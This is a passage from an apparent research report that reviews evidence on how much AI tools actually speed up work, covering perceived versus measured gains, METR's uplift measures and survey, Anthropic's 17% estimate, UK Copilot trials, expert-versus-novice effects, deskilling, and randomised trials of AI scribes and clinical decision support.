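People may also mistake less effort for less time. *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) used a hidden clock to time 836 American adults on short tasks, such as naming ten Olympic medallists. Some worked alone and others could use GPT-4o, by then an old model. Another 401 people only predicted how long the tasks would take. Their predictions for working alone were accurate on average, but they underestimated the time with AI by almost a minute. AI saved about 26 seconds on the harder tasks but no time overall. It made the work feel easier, by 0.61 points on a seven-point scale, which Yu and colleagues suggest may be why people expect it to be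 faster.

*The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) describes a very similar experiment, in which people predicted they would take 43 seconds with AI and took 86. Experience didn't correct the mistake. People who had just done a task with AI were less likely to agree that the next ones would be faster to do alone. These were ordinary adults doing tasks of a minute or two, where typing the question takes up much of the time, so the size of their error is weak evidence of how wrong a programmer would be about a week's work. But programmers probably also overestimate how much time AI saves them. AI still saves effort, which is a real benefit but different from the time savings people report.

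Memorable successes also raise people's estimates of how much AI helps. Suppose AI saves someone three hours on one job and wastes ten minutes on each of 19 others. They have lost ten minutes overall, but they will remember the three hours. Memorable failures can have the opposite effect. A programmer who causes an outage with AI-written code, as Newport's engineer did, may underrate the tool for months.

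People can easily overlook the time they spend checking and repairing AI output when they estimate how much faster it makes them. *Unanticipated Effects of Generative AI on Expertise Pathways and Performance Perception* (2026) found that system administrators who described AI doing a full day's task in 15 to 30 minutes also did substantial unseen work to make the results usable. If AI generates an eight-hour job in half an hour and the user spends two more hours checking and fixing it, the job gets done 3.2 times as fast, but a user who forgets those two hours will say 16 times. Neither figure includes any time that colleagues spend finding the remaining mistakes.

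### Novelty, pressure and old impressions

Enthusiasm for new tools fades. The UK Department for Business and Trade's *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025) reports that daily use peaked at 50% of licence holders on 8 October 2024, in the pilot's second week, and averaged 30% on working days. A survey that week would have reached users when they were most enthusiastic, but it might also have underestimated the tool, because beginners haven't yet learned what it is good for. Once the novelty wears off, people may misremember how long work took without the tool. The system administrators had grown so used to working with AI that manual work felt frustratingly slow, which makes it easy to exaggerate how slow it used to be.

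Employees also have reasons to tell their managers that AI saves time, especially when those managers have just bought it. For *AI and Time at Work*, Lazer, Uslu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 20,275 American workers that summer. In workplaces where almost everyone used AI, 66% of workers said their employer now expected more of them, compared with 25% where only a few people used it. *Workers feel pressure to use AI and show off to bosses* (Hale, 2026) reports that employees are lying about how much AI has helped them.

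Some employers create the opposite pressure. *Remember When Bosses Were Forcing Their Workers to Use AI?* (Tangermann, 2026) describes experiments in which supervisors decided whether to trust an employee's report. They trusted it 68% of the time if the employee had worked without AI and 24% of the time if the employee had used it. People who work for such a supervisor will keep quiet about any time they saved. In a survey covered in TechRadar's *It's not just you*, 24% of workers had dismissed AI tools as not useful even when the tools had helped them. Pressure probably inflates reported gains at companies that promote AI, and may reduce them elsewhere.

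Sceptics make AI look worse than it is when they judge it from a single try of an old model. About 10% of the workers surveyed by Lazer and colleagues had tried AI only once or twice. A lawyer who gave up on a chatbot in 2023 after catching it inventing a court case remembers it accurately, but that product no longer exists. Opinions can go out of date much faster, as Karpathy's did within about four months.

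Among people who use AI for work at least monthly, 51% say it is making people in their line of work more productive, compared with 10% of everyone else. A survey of users will therefore be much more favorable to AI than a survey of the whole profession. Non-users aren't necessarily out of date, since many of them may have jobs in which AI is useless, and people who find a tool useless stop using it.

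### When AI changes which tasks people do

Even someone who timed everything perfectly could badly misjudge how much AI helps, because of task substitution. AI makes some tasks cheap, people do more of them, and the cheap tasks may not matter much. METR's note from May 2026 therefore separates three measures:

- Uplift on old tasks is how many times faster a person could do their pre-AI workload with AI.
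- Value uplift is how many times more valuable their total work has become, after they rearrange their time.
- Uplift on new tasks is how many times longer their present workload would take without AI.

Under certain assumptions, the measures always come in the same order:

uplift on old tasks ≤ value uplift ≤ uplift on new tasks

The engineer from the start of this report, who splits eight hours evenly between documents and pull requests, shows why. The table compares that example with a more extreme one from METR, where a pull request takes five hours without AI and one hour with it. Value is again the square root of the number of documents times the number of pull requests.

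| | Pull requests twice as fast | Pull requests five times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| Day without AI | 4 documents, 4 pull requests | 4 documents, 0.8 pull requests |
| Day with AI | 4 documents, 8 pull requests | 4 documents, 4 pull requests |
| Uplift on old tasks | 8 hours / 6 hours: 33% | 8 hours / 4.8 hours: 67% |
| Value uplift | √32 / √16: 41% | √16 / √3.2: 124% |
| Uplift on new tasks | 12 hours / 8 hours: 50% | 24 hours / 8 hours: 200% |

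In the extreme case, the engineer could truthfully report a gain of 67% or of 200%, and neither is the gain in value.

The rise in value must be between 67% and 200%. With AI, the engineer could finish the old day's work in 4.8 hours and use the rest of the eight-hour day to do more of everything in the same proportions, producing 67% more value. The engineer would choose a different mix only if it were worth at least as much, so value rises by at least 67%. Without AI, the new day's work would take 24 hours, so in eight hours the engineer could do a third of each part of it, for a third of the value. The mix the engineer chose before AI must have been worth at least that much, so value can't have more than tripled, which is a rise of 200%.

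A similar confusion arises when people say that AI makes them g times as fast on a share s of their work. Cunningham (2026), in *LLM Time-Saving and Demand Theory*, asks how the overall gain changes if one measures that share before or after adopting AI. The two answers are:

share of the old hours: uplift on old tasks = 1 / (1 − s + s/g)

share of the present hours: uplift on new tasks = 1 − s + s·g

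If someone says "half my work is five times faster" with a language model, their overall speedup is 1.67 times if they mean half of the hours they worked before using it, and 3 times if they mean half of the hours they work now. Few surveys ask respondents which they mean.

The argument for the order, which *Formal Uplift* (Cunningham and Whitfill, 2026) proves in full, assumes that doing twice as much of everything is worth twice as much. It also assumes that people know how much AI speeds up each task and divide their time to produce as much value as possible. METR lists several reasons this may not hold. People act on the speedup they perceive rather than the real one. They may spend time on a tool now because they expect it to pay off later. It is often unclear where one task ends and another begins, and employers find it very hard to give people an incentive to be as productive as possible.

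If these assumptions fail, the order can even reverse. Suppose the engineer in the first example enjoys writing documents with AI so much that they now spend seven hours a day on it, although AI doesn't make this work any faster. In the remaining hour, the engineer completes two pull requests. The uplift on old tasks is still 33%, but the new day's work would have taken nine hours without AI. The uplift on new tasks is therefore only about 13%, while value has fallen by 6%.

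The gap between perceived and actual gains is widest for what METR calls Cadillac tasks, which people do only because AI has made them quick. *Formal Uplift* gives the example of one of its two authors, who began building personal apps with Claude Code once the model could produce a working app on the first try. Work that would have taken months now took minutes, which can feel like an enormous gain. But he had built almost no such apps before, which suggests they were never worth much to him.

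In its report on the 2026 survey, METR gives the example of an academic who spends four hours of a 40-hour week using AI to make a website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. The other 36 hours go as before. The uplift on new tasks is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 30 = 3.9, so the academic could honestly say that the week's work would have taken almost four times as long without AI. If the website is worth no more than four hours of ordinary work, the academic has gained nothing.

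### Anthropic's estimate of 17%

In November 2025 Anthropic estimated what its models could do for the American economy. It had Claude read 100,000 conversations with users and estimate how long each task would have taken a professional without AI and how long it took with AI. By Claude's estimates, the average task would have taken about 90 minutes without AI, and AI cut that time by about 80%. Anthropic then matched the conversations to O*NET, an American database of the tasks that make up each occupation.

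METR summarises the rest of the calculation. The tasks for which people regularly use Claude make up about 11% of work, weighted by wages, so the gain is roughly:

0.11 × ln 5 ≈ 0.177

METR rounds this to 17%. Anthropic assumes that adoption takes ten years and reports the gain as 1.8% a year.

The logarithm comes from Hulten's theorem, a standard way of adding up gains across an economy. Applying it to a change this large assumes that people keep spending the same share of their time on each kind of work after that work gets faster, as the engineer did in METR's examples. For the extreme example, the theorem gives ½ × ln 5 ≈ 0.80. This is the logarithm of 2.24, so the value uplift is 124%, as before.

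METR thinks the 11% is probably too high, even though it comes from the old mix of tasks, which alone might make it too low. The reason is that each O*NET task is a group of different tasks. Suppose a translator used to spend nine hours on difficult contracts and one on simple paragraphs, and AI makes the paragraphs five times as fast but doesn't help with the contracts. The translator asks Claude only about paragraphs, so the conversations show a fivefold speedup. Applying that speedup to all ten hours gives a saving of eight hours, when the true saving is 48 minutes.

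How much this matters depends on how mixed the groups are, which nobody has measured. If the fivefold speedup applies to only half of the 11%, the formula gives about 9% instead of 17%. Anthropic also admits that people bring Claude the tasks it is best at, and that the conversations don't show the time people spend checking its work. On the other hand, the calculation assumes no gain on tasks missing from the conversations and no improvement in the models. The 17% is best read as what would follow if Claude's time estimates were right and applied to all the work in each group.

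### METR's survey of 349 technical workers

In its early 2026 survey, METR asked about speed and value separately to try to account for task substitution. The median respondent said their tasks would have taken three times as long without AI. METR also asked how long equally valuable work would have taken without AI, how many copies of the respondent without AI the team would have to hire, and what fraction of the value would remain without AI. The medians for these three questions about value were between 1.4x and 2x.

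The answers about time and about the fraction of value differed noticeably. They should have matched, since someone who would need twice as long without AI should produce half the value without it in the same time. The mismatch suggests that people find even carefully worded questions hard to answer. METR was also surprised that the gap between speed and value wasn't larger.

Kwa notes that the median estimate among Anthropic's staff in March 2026 was a 4x gain in output, well above his own central estimate of a 2.5x gain in value. METR guesses that people answering Anthropic's surveys have their new tasks in mind, which would inflate the figure.

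METR's own employees reported the lowest value gains of any group. They may know about the perception gap and correct or overcorrect for it. They may also do different work, or be less able to shift towards the tasks AI does best. METR weakly favors the view that its staff's estimates are more accurate. If so, other respondents would have given lower numbers had they known about the earlier trial.

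METR also looked closely at the seven people who claimed a gain of at least 10x on two or more of the value questions, and did not confirm a tenfold gain in value for any of them. It could properly check only two claims, using public results of the work, and was confident that both people were exaggerating. It was suspicious of two more because their claims didn't fit what it knew about AI agents. One person did seem to have agents doing an impressive amount of work, but METR thought this was a gain in speed or quantity rather than value. The last two had given too little information to judge.

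The sample in METR's survey is another weakness. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part, and many of the other respondents were METR staff and their contacts. People who finish a long survey about AI have probably thought about it more than most, or have unusual views.

When asked about March 2025, the middle of METR's first trial, the median survey respondent recalled a gain of 1.3x. The trial measured a slowdown. Both could be right, because the survey covered different people doing different work. But programmers in the trial believed they had gained about as much, and they were wrong by a factor of about 1.5. They thought tasks took 0.8 times as long with AI, when the tasks actually took 1.19 times as long. Dividing the survey's 2026 medians of 1.4–2x by the same factor would give roughly 0.9–1.3x. This isn't a proper correction, because nobody knows whether people misjudge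 the tools of 2026 by as much, but an error that large would eliminate the gain at the low end of the range.

### Two British evaluations of the same assistant

In late 2024 the British government trialled Microsoft 365 Copilot, the office assistant whose advertising the American watchdog examined. The Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025) covered 20,000 employees in 12 organisations and found that users saved an average of 26 minutes a day, or 13 working days a year. A ministerial statement made on the day of publication, included in UK Parliament's *AI in Government* (2025), said that the experiment used "a robust methodology".

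Towards the end of the trial, 7,115 users estimated how much time Copilot saved them each day by choosing a band, from less than five minutes to more than an hour. Nobody timed their work. The researchers averaged the midpoints of the bands, counting the top one as 60 minutes. They acknowledged that the savings were self-reported and that they couldn't tell how people had spent the time they saved. The average leaves out about two-thirds of licence holders, who may well have used Copilot less.

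The Department for Business and Trade, one of the 12 organisations, published its own evaluation in August 2025. Microsoft's records show that the department's licence holders used Copilot for an average of 1.14 actions per working day. At that rate, each action would have to save about 23 minutes to save 26 minutes a day. The department's staff estimated that help with an email saved about 12 minutes. The 26-minute figure therefore probably overstates the saving for a typical licence holder, though it may be a fair average of what keen users believed.

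The department also relied mainly on estimates from its own staff, 300 of whom kept a diary for a week, but it asked better questions. For each use of Copilot, it asked whether they had used the output and whether they would have done the task at all without Copilot. If either answer was no, it counted the time as lost. The average saving then fell from 2 hours to 0.6 for data analysis, and from 0.8 hours to zero for presentations. Generating images went from saving 1.5 hours to adding half an hour. The saving for drafting documents fell only from 1.5 hours to 1.3.

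The unadjusted figures are too high for the same reason as uplift on new tasks, because they count every extra image as hours saved. The adjusted figures are too low because they give extra work no value. The true value should lie between the two if the diary keepers estimated their times correctly.

To check those estimates, the department watched 11 people do assigned tasks, six with Copilot and five without. Someone who didn't know which results came from Copilot users scored them from 1 to 5 for accuracy and quality.

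| Task | Time with Copilot | Time without | Accuracy with / without | Quality with / without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data analysis in Excel | 25:01 | 20:33 | 1.5 / 2.7 | 1.5 / 2.7 |
| PowerPoint slides | 10:47 | 18:30 | 1.5 / 5 | 1 / 2 |
| Summarising reports | 12:37 | 41:34 | 4 / 2.5 | 4 / 3 |
| Writing emails | 7:30 | 7:43 | 4.3 / 4 | 4.7 / 3.5 |

Copilot users summarised reports in less than a third of the time and did it better. But they were slower and worse at data analysis, which the diary keepers had rated among the tasks where Copilot saved the most time. They finished their slides sooner, but the slides were much less accurate, and a survey that measures only time saved would not show that.

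The department overstated how well the observed tasks matched the diaries when it cited their similar trends as evidence that bias had little effect on the savings. The results conflicted on two of the four tasks. Each group also had only two or three people, so one unusually slow worker could produce any of these differences. The observed tasks are a better kind of evidence than the 26-minute figure, but there are far too few to replace it.

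The department found no robust evidence that the time savings had made it more productive, though it had collected little data on this. Some users told interviewers they had spent the saved time on training or a lunchtime walk.

### What testimony can establish

Personal accounts are much better at showing where AI helps than how much it helps, as METR's first trial suggested. The British department used its diaries to choose which tasks to observe, selecting from those with the best and worst reported savings. The observed sessions supported the diary reports about summaries but contradicted those about data analysis.

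People are also the best judges of how hard their work feels and whether they want to keep a tool. In the larger British trial, 82% of users said they wouldn't want to go back to working without Copilot. One civil servant with a hearing disability could finally relax in meetings, because anything they missed would be in Copilot's notes. That benefit would be worth having even if Copilot saved no time. METR's median respondent said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI for a month, though METR considers this weak evidence, since some people offered more than they earn.

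Specific complaints can be more useful than overall ratings. Civil servants in legal and policy roles told the department that Copilot did little for them beyond simple tasks, and one explained that with legal text "it's important that every word is right". A trial could measure how much time these workers lose to checking, but only if its designers knew to measure it.

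## Whether experts gain more or less than beginners

The time it takes to check an assistant's work also affects who gains most from it. A senior lawyer can spot a wrong word in a contract faster than a trainee, but could also have written the contract faster without help. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma, Koedinger and colleagues, 2026) sorts earlier findings into three rival claims: AI helps weaker workers most, it helps experts most, or it hinders experts.

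Most early studies suggested that beginners gain more from AI than experts do. METR's first trial is the best-known evidence that AI can hinder experts. The claim that experts gain more has relied more on testimony. For example, a lawyer named Kercher told Fortune (2025) that the most senior lawyers often get the most from AI because they have the expertise to prompt it well.

### A draft that someone has to check

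The earlier calculation for freelance projects, in which the expert redoes whatever the agent gets wrong, works for any task. If the task takes T minutes without AI, prompting and checking take c minutes, and the draft is usable with probability p, the average time with AI is:

c + (1 − p)T

This is less than T only if pT is greater than c, so the share of usable drafts has to be higher than c/T.

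For an expert who needs 30 minutes to do a task alone and 12 to prompt the AI and check its draft, AI saves time only if more than 40% of drafts are usable. A beginner who needs 90 minutes alone and the same 12 with AI saves time if more than 13% are usable. If 30% are usable, AI adds an average of three minutes to the expert's work and saves the beginner 15. METR's first trial fits this pattern because AI slowed programmers more on tasks they could do from memory, which take them little time alone.

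But beginners rarely check as fast or as well as experts. The table shows what happens if half the drafts are usable, with times in minutes.

| | Time alone | Prompting and checking | Usable drafts needed to save time | Average time with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 30 | 12 | over 40% | 27 |
| Beginner who checks as fast | 90 | 12 | over 13% | 57 |
| Beginner who checks slowly | 90 | 45 | over 50% | 90 |
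| Beginner who checks fast but misses half the bad drafts | 90 | 12 | none | 34.5 |

A beginner who checks slowly needs more of the tool's drafts to be good than an expert does before it saves time. A beginner who misses errors seems to gain the most, and would seem to save time even if every draft were bad. But a quarter of this beginner's finished work is wrong. If each mistake later takes someone K minutes to fix, the real saving is 55.5 − K/4 minutes, which disappears once K passes 222. For a beginner who checks slowly and also misses half the bad drafts, the saving disappears once K passes 90.

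Experts often have to review the code that beginners produce with AI. *Novice Developers Produce Larger Review Overhead for Project Maintainers while Vibe Coding* (2026) makes this argument about open-source software, where the reviewers are project maintainers.

Experts could also gain more than beginners if they get better drafts by asking for the right thing. If 80% of an expert's drafts are usable and only 30% of a beginner's, and both take 12 minutes to check a draft, the expert saves 40% of the time and the beginner 17%. Better models could undo this. If every draft were usable and both people still spent 12 minutes on it, they would take the same time. The expert would then be ahead only by checking faster or knowing what to ask for.

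### What older tools did

The most influential evidence that AI narrows the gap between beginners and experts comes from *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025). It studied customer-support agents at a software company that gradually introduced a now-outdated assistant based on GPT-3. The study used difference-in-differences to compare agents who had the assistant with those who did not yet have it. Agents with the assistant resolved 15% more issues per hour on average, according to the International Center for Law & Economics (2026). Brookings reports a sample of 5,000 agents and a gain of 34% for novice and low-skilled workers, with minimal effects for the most experienced.

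The assistant had learned from successful agents' conversations and passed their methods on to beginners, as *Verified, not generated* (2026) points out. The best agents could hardly gain much from a tool that imitated them. The study is therefore good evidence that AI can spread know-how within a firm, but weak evidence about whether a general-purpose model can help a specialist.

Dell'Acqua and colleagues ran a field experiment with management consultants at Boston Consulting Group and first circulated the results in 2023. On tasks within GPT-4's ability, the model made consultants faster, improved their work and narrowed the performance gap between them. On a task beyond its ability, consultants with GPT-4 were 19% less likely to find a correct solution than those without it, as Yao (2026) recounts in *When the Scaffold Stays On*. Many of these trained professionals failed to reject a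 bad answer. Dell'Acqua and colleagues call the boundary between what the model can and can't do a "jagged frontier", because a task beyond its ability may look no harder than one within it.

Wiles, Krayer and colleagues, in *Generative AI and the Temporary Upskilling of Knowledge Workers*, tested whether BCG consultants could use ChatGPT, then running on GPT-4, to do data science beyond their own skills. The abstract gives a sample of 573. The researchers designed three tasks, in coding, statistics and prediction, that ChatGPT couldn't solve alone. One group had 20 minutes of training in ChatGPT. The control group had 20 minutes on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, and other public resources. Each person then got two of the tasks, with 90 minutes per task.

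Consultants with ChatGPT beat the control group by 49 percentage points on coding, 20 on statistics and 17 on prediction, on a scale where the average data scientist scored zero. As a group, they still scored below the data scientists, who worked without AI and might have done better with it. But the consultants who had some coding skill matched the data scientists on coding and statistics.

The consultants who had used ChatGPT lost their advantage without it, doing no better than the control group on later technical questions. They were also worse at guessing which problems ChatGPT could solve, which people need to know before trusting a draft. Only 487 of the 986 consultants who entered the trial submitted work on the tasks. If ChatGPT affected who finished, the comparison could overstate or understate its effect.

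*Verified, not generated* suggests why some studies find that AI narrows the gaps between weaker and stronger users and others don't. AI narrows these gaps when it supplies expertise that weaker users lack, or when its output is reliably good. It widens them or does harm when users have to judge the output themselves, as when Kenyan entrepreneurs had to decide which parts of an AI's open-ended business advice to follow. In the model above, c and m (the share of bad drafts that a person misses) matter much less if somebody else has already made sure that p is high.

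Experts can do worse with AI even in their own field. Yao describes an experiment on writing advertisements in which a language model that drafted the text lowered the quality of experts' ads. Non-experts' work improved when a model only commented on their own drafts.

### Has the pattern reversed with agents?

An agent takes many steps between human checks, which could make knowing the subject more valuable. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examines about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. A model read each transcript and rated how much the user seemed to know about the specific task. An accountant who has never used Python counts as an expert if they tell Claude exactly which accounting rules a script must enforce, while a senior engineer asking a first question about an unfamiliar programming language counts as a beginner.

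Novices reached "verified success" in 15% of sessions, compared with 28–33% for users rated intermediate or higher. Verified success means that the model judged the session successful and found hard evidence, such as passing tests. After a session ran into trouble, 4% of novices and 15% of experts still reached verified success. Novices gave up without any code in 19% of these sessions, compared with 5–7% for everyone else. Claude also took about 12 actions per prompt from an expert, compared with five per prompt from a novice.

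Most of the improvement came between novice and intermediate, so a working knowledge of the subject was nearly as useful as mastery. Knowing how to program mattered less. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs had verified success 34% of the time, and people in other jobs 29%. The tool seems to narrow the gap in coding skill, while people who understand the problem get more out of it.

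These figures can't show that experts gain more from AI, because they don't include anyone working without it. If experts using Claude Code succeed twice as often as novices using it, but would have succeeded five times as often without it, the tool has narrowed the gap. The expertise ratings may also be partly circular. The model rated users as less expert if Claude often had to correct them, and sessions with many corrections probably also go badly for other reasons. Anthropic did compare sessions of the same kind, value, month and subject, which rules out the simplest explanation, that experts chose easier work.

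Ma and colleagues gave 20 professionals at a large technology company 30 minutes to work with GitHub Copilot's agent, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, on a test the company had used to hire data scientists. The task was to build a model that predicts which employees will leave, but the data did not record who had left. When given the task in a single prompt, the agent tends to invent the missing information from some of the other columns and then predict it from those same columns. The resulting model looks more than 90% accurate but is worthless. Of the 15 participants who trained a model, 11 produced one with this flaw.

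Six of the 12 novices produced a complete working analysis, compared with two of the eight experts. The experts' work was slightly more valid (59% against 50%), and they understood much more of it (51% against 22%). Two experts but no novices noticed that their model was circular. Two designers handed in complete notebooks but scored zero for understanding. Judged by speed, the novices did better, much like the beginner in the last row of the table.

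Experts didn't always check the work carefully either. Three of the eight also scored zero for understanding. One expert handed the work to three sub-agents and ran out of time before reviewing the result.

Ma and colleagues rightly present these results as hypotheses, since they studied only 20 people from one company. The time limit also matters, because job applicants originally had several days for the task. They cite earlier work suggesting that AI narrows skill differences when time is short and amplifies expertise when time is ample.

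Skill at using AI may be separate from skill at the job. Anand and Idan (2026), in *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, randomly assigned 179 students, mostly engineering undergraduates, to study a technical subject for three days with either the free version of ChatGPT or ordinary resources. ChatGPT raised test scores on average. The ability to question the model and verify its answers predicted who gained, while grades and prior knowledge did not. Students who lacked that ability gained little or even did worse. But the subject was language models, so students who were good at using ChatGPT may have had a head start that they wouldn't have in, say, tax law.

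It is therefore too early to say that the old pattern has reversed. Cui and colleagues found that junior programmers gained more from autocomplete, while He and colleagues found similar gains at all levels of seniority with newer tools. A recent randomised trial with professionals still suggests that AI narrows the gap between juniors and seniors, at least while they are using it. Google Research's *Does better work always mean better workers?*, by the economist David Autor and Google's Tanya Rodchenko, describes a three-month trial with 133 patent lawyers at 11 American firms. Of these, 90 were randomly assigned an AI writing tool and 43 worked without it. *Google과 NBER이 공개한 특허변호사 133명과 AI의 협업 실험 결과* (Park, 2026), a detailed Korean summary, reports that the tool raised the quality of drafts by 0.34 standard deviations (roughly ten percentile points) after ten days and by 0.38 after 90. Lawyers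 with less than seven years' experience improved more than their seniors. However, the tool was a writing assistant rather than an agent, and the trial began in May 2025.

### Losing the skill that checking needs

At the end of the patent trial, all the lawyers corrected an error-filled application without AI. Those who had used the tool for three months scored 0.32 standard deviations higher on average than those who had not, according to The Signal's *Human Advancement* (2026). Among senior lawyers, the difference was 0.45. Among juniors, there was no average difference, but those who had used the tool had more good results and more poor ones. Autor called AI a "performance equalizer, but a skill-disequalizer" in an interview with Lichtenberg (2026), *The economist behind the ‘China shock’ says AI is a paradoxical ‘skill-disequalizer’*.

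The juniors in this trial are weak support for that conclusion, because only 24 of them took the unaided test and seven of those were in the control group. Google also supplied the tool, paid for the trial and employed six of the seven authors. The average result is firmer, and it is evidence against the fear that a few months of using AI will make professionals worse at their jobs.

Yao cites a more worrying result from medicine. After doctors began using AI in colonoscopies, the rate at which they found adenomas (growths that can turn into cancer) in procedures without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study was observational, so a change in patients or workload could explain some of the fall, but losing a fifth of detections is serious. The tool was also an image-recognition system, not a language model. Doctors may have fared worse than the patent lawyers because the tool did the searching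 for them by pointing out growths, while the lawyers still had to work on the text.

Studies of learners also suggest that much depends on how people use the tool. In one that Yao describes, high-school students with ordinary ChatGPT got 48% better grades on maths practice but 17% worse grades on an exam taken without it. Students with a version that gave hints did not do worse on the exam. In Anthropic's trial with an unfamiliar code library, the AI group did worse on the quiz overall. People in that group who asked for explanations still learned the library, while those who had AI write or debug the code scored far lower. Participants chose how to use the AI, so those who asked for explanations may simply have been more motivated. Customer-support agents also seem to have learned from their AI assistant, since they still handled chats faster during its outages than before they got it.

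In a University of Minnesota trial, about 100 law students used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro either from the start or only for final editing, according to Midwest Frontier AI. Daniel Schwarcz, one of the researchers, explains in the American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?* that those who used it early did better on a later task without it. But when all the students used AI to revise their memos, weak memos improved and strong ones got worse. Minnesota Law Magazine's *Research Insights* (2026) cautions that the tasks were more structured than much legal work and that the long-term effects are unknown.

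Yao's own study follows 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming website, over years rather than weeks. Yao looked for people who began solving more problems at the first attempt with fewer quick corrections, as someone using AI might. Ordinary users who showed this pattern more strongly improved slightly less, by about 6% of the average rating gain. Among users who had qualified for elite contests that ban AI, there was no clear link. This fits the idea that strong programmers use AI to practise and weaker ones use it to avoid practising. But Yao couldn't see who used AI, and the difference between the groups only just reaches statistical significance.

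Beginners may have more to lose than experts because they haven't built the skill yet. Cline (2026) argues that an experienced lawyer notices when an AI memo misses an important case because they once made that mistake and someone corrected them. A junior who reviews AI drafts from the first day never gets that experience. If so, firms could get better work from juniors for years before running short of people who can check it.

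For people who are already experts, how much harm comes from relying on these tools depends on how fast the tools improve. Suppose 20% of drafts are bad and an expert misses a tenth of those, so 2% of the finished work is wrong. If years of reliance lead the expert to miss 30% of bad drafts instead, 6% of the finished work is wrong. But if the tools have improved by then and only 5% of drafts are bad, the share falls to 1.5%, less than at the start. This assumes that the remaining errors are no harder to spot, which is doubtful, since the mistakes better models still make may be mainly the ones that take an expert to notice.

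## What trials in medicine, law and design found

Outside programming, the best trials with practising experts come from medicine, where hospitals have given AI tools to randomly chosen doctors and measured their ordinary work. Most legal trials have used students, and a recent design trial was written up entirely by employees of the company whose tool it tested.

### Software that writes a doctor's notes

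An AI scribe records a doctor's conversation with a patient and drafts a note for the medical record, and the doctor then checks the draft. *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025) reports a two-month trial that began in November 2024 with 238 doctors from 14 specialties. Each doctor was randomly assigned to Microsoft's DAX Copilot, a rival product called Nabla, or a control group that worked as usual.

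Doctors with Nabla spent 9.5% less time per note than the control group, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.8% to 17.2%. Doctors with DAX spent 1.7% less, with an interval from 9.4% less to 5.9% more, so DAX had no clear effect. The gap between the two products is close to what chance could produce, though Nabla may be the better one.

The doctors used each scribe in only about a third of their visits. If Nabla made no difference to the other notes, it must have cut writing time by roughly a third where doctors used it (9.5 / 29.5 ≈ 32%). But they probably chose the visits where they expected it to help, so using it everywhere wouldn't necessarily save a third.

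Doctors with either scribe reported less burnout than the control group, and by similar amounts, although only Nabla clearly saved time. Similarly, in the experiments with short tasks, AI made the work feel easier but no faster. Doctors also said both products "occasionally" made clinically significant errors.

In *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence*, Afshar and Baumann describe a trial at the University of Wisconsin with 66 clinicians, who had a median of 14 years in practice. The clinicians started using Abridge's AI scribe in three waves, in random order. All had said they were willing to use it, and the median clinician used it for 71% of notes, about twice the rate in the other trial.

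Time spent on notes fell by about 20 minutes per eight-hour day (range 15 to 26). The researchers calculated this after removing the most extreme 0.5% of observations, because converting everyone's time to an eight-hour day had produced some absurd values. (A doctor who sees patients for half an hour and writes notes for an hour would count as writing notes for 16 hours a day.) Work outside clinic hours fell by about 11 minutes after a similar correction, but this drop could be chance. Consultant360 quotes the researchers' conclusion that the scribe reduced exhaustion but did not significantly increase professional fulfilment.

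The Wisconsin hospital saved money as well as doctors' time. It used to pay people to write notes remotely for 250 clinicians. It now does so for 35, and costs have fallen by $4.4 million.

The largest study of AI scribes was observational. *Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity* (Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues, April 2026) compared 1,809 clinicians who got a scribe with 6,772 who did not, at five American academic health systems. At four of the five, clinicians chose whether to have one. Using difference-in-differences, the researchers estimated that clinicians with a scribe spent 16 fewer minutes on documentation per eight hours of scheduled patient time (confidence interval 13.7 to 18.3), a saving of about 10%.

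Adopters' total time in the records system fell by 13 minutes, or 3%, and their work outside scheduled hours did not clearly change. Rotenstein and colleagues suggest that clinicians spent some of the saved time on other work in the same system, such as checking notes and answering patients' messages.

Adopters' unadjusted average documentation time fell by about seven minutes, while everyone else's rose by about seven. These averages understate the fall among adopters because they include some months before each person got the tool. Still, part of the 16 minutes depends on assuming that adopters' documentation time would otherwise have risen too.

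### How 16 minutes a day became 16 minutes a visit

2 Minute Medicine, a site that summarises medical research, reported this result in May 2026 under a headline saying that scribes save "16 minutes per encounter". The paper's figure is 16 minutes per eight hours of scheduled patients.

The paper's own figures show that the scribe can't have saved 16 minutes per visit. Before they had a scribe, adopters spent 2.68 hours, or 161 minutes, on documentation per eight scheduled hours. If each appointment lasts half an hour, that is 16 visits with only about ten minutes of documentation each. The true saving would be about one minute per visit. In Singapore, where observers timed nine clinicians for *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe Among Clinicians and Patients*, documentation took only 5.3 minutes per consultation without a scribe and 4.5 with one.

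The wrong unit also implies that a doctor would gain more than four hours a day, enough to see eight more patients. Adopters in the study saw about one more patient every two weeks.

The mistake is understandable, because the paper's box of key points gives the 16 minutes without a denominator, and someone who reads only the box has to guess it. RheumNow described the savings as "daily", which is about right for a clinician with a full day of appointments. "Per encounter" is another small change of wording, but it makes the effect 16 times as large. This exaggeration arose without a vendor's help, unlike the growth of GitHub's 55%. Comparing the claimed saving with the time the task normally takes would have caught the error.

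### Better notes, but no clear change in patients' health

Process measures describe how people do the work, such as how long a note takes to write and how good it is. A final outcome is the result the work is meant to achieve, such as the patient's recovery. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial that measured both kinds in 9,691 patients at 16 clinics in and around Nairobi between April and July 2025.

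The trial involved 103 clinical officers, who hold a three-year diploma and provide much of Kenya's primary care because doctors are scarce. Researchers gave 52 of them, chosen at random, an assistant that ran on GPT-4o. It analysed what they typed into the patient's record and automatically displayed a green, yellow or red signal with advice.

Doctors who reviewed 2,000 of the visits rated the notes written with AI more highly. With AI, the odds of an appropriate treatment plan were 1.71 times as high, and the odds of an appropriate diagnosis were 1.74 times as high. If half the plans written without AI were appropriate, about 63% of those written with it would be. The median consultation took 11 minutes in both groups.

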